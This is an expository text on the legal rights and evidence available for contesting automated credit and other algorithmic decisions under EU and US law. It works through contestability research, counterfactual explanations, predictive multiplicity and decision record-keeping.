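Article 86 gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when a person made the final decision. A bank would therefore have to explain how its loan officer used the score, which no feature attribution can show.

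The right covers credit scoring, but the Act's list of high-risk uses exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so a customer whose payment is blocked by a bank's system to detect fraud cannot use it. Article 86 also excludes safety systems for water, gas and electricity supply, although they are on the list. Users whose posts a social network removes have to rely on the Digital Services Act, which entitles them to a statement of the facts, the rule applied and any use of automation.

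An amending law that changed the dates of application came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, the sections that contain Articles 13 and 14 apply to credit scoring and the other listed uses only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it seems to have applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those has also been postponed. A lender could argue that the Article 86 right has no practical effect until December 2027, and the amended dates do not settle the point.

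The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a clearer right. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention. This includes the right to get a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, to give their own view, and to request a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses credit must tell the consumer about the automated processing and how to contest the result. These duties apply even if the processing isn't the sole basis of the decision, so a lender can't avoid them by having an employee approve each score.

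### Specific reasons in American credit denials

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, or to tell them how to get those reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, these must be the principal reasons for the refusal, and "you did not reach the qualifying score" is not sufficient. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must name the factors that affected the decision, even if their connection with creditworthiness is not obvious. It does not have to explain how or why they counted against the applicant.

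The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons for a scored application. One is to list the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, and another is to use the average for all applicants instead. Both are feature attributions, but their different comparison groups can produce different lists. For example, a short credit history may be typical of all applicants but unusual among those who just passed, so it might appear only on the first list. Either list would be lawful, but neither would show that the refusal was right.

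In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders using complex models must still give accurate and specific reasons, and can't just tick the closest item on a sample form. The Bureau can withdraw the circulars, but the duty is in the statute, which has no exception for complex models.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act may be more useful to someone who suspects an error in the data. A lender that refuses credit because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. Neither Act requires the lender to reconsider once the applicant has had the report corrected.

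### Four ways a decision can be wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what should persuade a bank by its own standards. Recourse accepts a decision and looks for a way to get a different one later, whereas contestability starts from the possibility that the decision was wrong. They distinguish four levels of error, from the weakest ground for an appeal to the strongest:

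- **Somewhere inaccuracy:** the classifier's probability is wrong for some similar applicant.
- **Somewhere contestability:** the decision would be wrong for some similar applicant.
- **Epistemic contestability:** this applicant's true data do not warrant this decision under the bank's own threshold.
- **Normative contestability:** the decision is wrong in fact, because the refused applicant would have repaid.

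A bank's decision can be correct at the third level and wrong at the fourth, because some people with poor prospects do repay for reasons no bank could have foreseen, such as winning the lottery.

Suppose a bank approves loans when the estimated probability of repayment is above 0.80, and it refuses an applicant who scores 0.74. She has been in her job for 24 months, and the nearest counterfactual is that with 25 months she would have scored 0.81. She reasonably objects that one month should not change the decision. If she is right, the classifier is wrong in one of the two cases. But it may be wrong in the 25-month case, which would mean the refusal was correct.

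Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general point with a toy classifier. Its only input, x, is the applicant's true probability of repayment, and anyone with x of at least 0.5 should get a loan. The classifier's score is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. With a cutoff score of 0.5, it approves applicants with x between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.20 but would approve one at 0.26. Both should be refused, so the counterfactual reveals a wrong approval at 0.26 rather than a wrong refusal at 0.20.

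LIME does no better. For an applicant at 0.60, it would correctly show that raising x lowers the score, which is the wrong direction. But the classifier makes the right decision for everyone within 0.1 of this applicant.

Real data can produce equally strange results. A decision tree trained on German credit records refused an applicant's request for 1,344 but would have approved one for 1,382. The team had let the tree grow without limit, and it classified only 68% of test cases correctly, whereas approving everyone would have been correct in about 70%. These results are a good reason to replace the tree, but they don't show that this applicant deserved the loan.

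The argument about anchors is less convincing. The paper considers an anchor that conflicts with a sound rule, for example that anyone with large savings and a long loan should be approved, but the rule does not cover the applicant in the paper's counterexample. If a sound rule did cover the applicant, the refusal would be wrong for that reason alone. Even then, the anchor would add nothing, so the conclusion about explanations still holds.

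### Three kinds of evidence for reversing a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision. The table applies them to the invented applicant.

| Evidence | In this case | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good classifiers disagree | Of 100 classifiers trained the same way, 55 refuse her and 45 approve her | A classifier picked at random is wrong about her at least 45% of the time |
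| An input is wrong | Her file lists debts of 12,000, but she owes 4,000; the corrected score is 0.84 | The bank's own rule requires approval |
| The classifier lacked a relevant fact | She has signed a contract for a permanent job | Her real chance of repayment may be above 0.80 |

Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate classifiers disagree about individuals. It can result from arbitrary choices developers make, such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose 55 of 100 such classifiers refuse an applicant and 45 approve. At least 45 are wrong, whichever decision is correct. The chance that a randomly chosen classifier is wrong about an applicant is therefore at least the smaller share.

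But this lower bound can never exceed 50%, so it can't show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It also ignores whether most of the classifiers approved or refused the applicant. If 90 classifiers approved her and the bank happened to use one of the 10 that refused, the bound would be only 10%, although her case would be stronger. Disagreement among the classifiers is a good reason for a person to review the decision, but hardly enough to reverse it.

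Evidence of a wrong input is the strongest of the three. The bank could reject it only by arguing that its own classifier is unreliable. The applicant needs to see her data and rerun the classifier with the correction, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access.

The classifier can't process the third kind, overruling evidence, because it has no input for a future job. A loan officer has to judge how much the contract matters. If the score is well calibrated, 0.74 means odds of repayment of about 2.8 to 1, and the threshold of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. To lift the applicant above the threshold, such a contract has to be more than about 1.4 times as common among similar applicants who repay as among those who don't. Few banks will have measured this ratio, so the two sides will have to negotiate.

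The paper also offers a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, even with an ideal classifier. This holds in general only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a bank with a threshold of 0.80 approves a group whose chance of repayment is 0.81, and is wrong about 19% of them. New evidence splits the group into equal halves with chances of 0.83 and 0.79. The bank now refuses the second half, so its error rate rises to 48%. The result still holds if the bank weighs mistakes by their cost, because a threshold of 0.80 implies that a bad loan costs four times as much as a wrong refusal.

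Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people access to all three kinds of evidence. The case is good for wrong inputs, since the CJEU confirmed that people may check the accuracy of their data. Overruling evidence fits the right to express a point of view. The case for access to evidence of predictive multiplicity is weaker, because it rests on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and on a recital about minimizing errors, and the CK judgment does not require an agency to train more classifiers.

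### When a counterfactual is enough to contest

The discussion so far accepts the bank's own principles. An applicant may also object to those principles, or to the use of a reason that the law forbids, and a model explanation can do much more to support these objections. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision, and define contestability by the first. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is clearly evidence that should trigger a review. It may also be enough to overturn the decision, because the wrong was the use of race itself.

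Other cases need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. A counterfactual could have shown that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have had to show that his condition lowered the result and was irrelevant to the work.

Huang and Grote also describe an invented patient whom a hospital's classifier rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that he would not be rated high risk if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets often contain little iron, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can use the explanation to see that his thalassemia is the outside fact to bring to an appeal, but only if he knows enough about iron and fatigue. The explanation doesn't prove the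 classifier wrong.

A counterfactual helps an applicant find an error in their data only if it happens to mention the incorrect information. The loan applicant's explanation mentioned her months in the job, so it would not have shown her that the bank had her debts wrong. Asking applicants to confirm their records would be simpler and would catch more mistakes.

Finding the right counterfactual is also hard because so many are true at once. A classifier might still reject someone after a change of race alone or sex alone, but accept them after both. A thorough check has to cover both single changes and combinations. An employer who chooses which counterfactual to disclose can easily choose a harmless one.

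Huang and Grote therefore want decision subjects to choose the queries themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the classifier. The number of queries would need a limit, because enough answers could reveal private data or let someone copy the classifier. This proposal is close to what-if access, although the two papers start from different ideas of what an appeal is for. It would take considerable resources, and nobody has yet shown that applicants with a case worker and a few queries win more of the appeals they deserve to win.

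### Records that let someone reconstruct a decision

An appeal can fail simply because nobody can establish what happened. In CK's case, a saved copy of the assessment that the phone company received would have let the court compare it with the one that CK saw. For each decision, the organization should keep:

- every input value as it stood at the time, with its source and date;
- the score, the threshold and the policy in force;
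- the exact version of the classifier and of the program that prepared its data, in a form that still runs;
- any explanation that the operator or decision subject saw, with the method and comparison data behind it;
- the operator's decision and reasons, including anything learned outside the system;
- any later correction or new evidence, and the result of the review.

Software can save most of this automatically, but only the operator can supply the fifth item. If an analyst releases a payment because the customer phoned to explain the new device, the inputs and score will not show why. A note written afterwards is weaker evidence, because people tend to remember reasons that fit the outcome.

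Keeping the old classifier matters because a retrained one may give a different score for the same person. A reviewer who reruns the case on the new version learns what the bank would decide today. That may be useful to the applicant, but it does not show whether the original decision was sound.

The legal minimum for keeping records may be too short for an appeal. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, a requirement postponed to December 2027 for credit scoring. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so a European bank has to justify how long it keeps the data, for instance by citing the time limit for complaints. The bank can test whether its records are good enough by picking a few old decisions at random and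 asking someone who was not involved to reproduce the scores.
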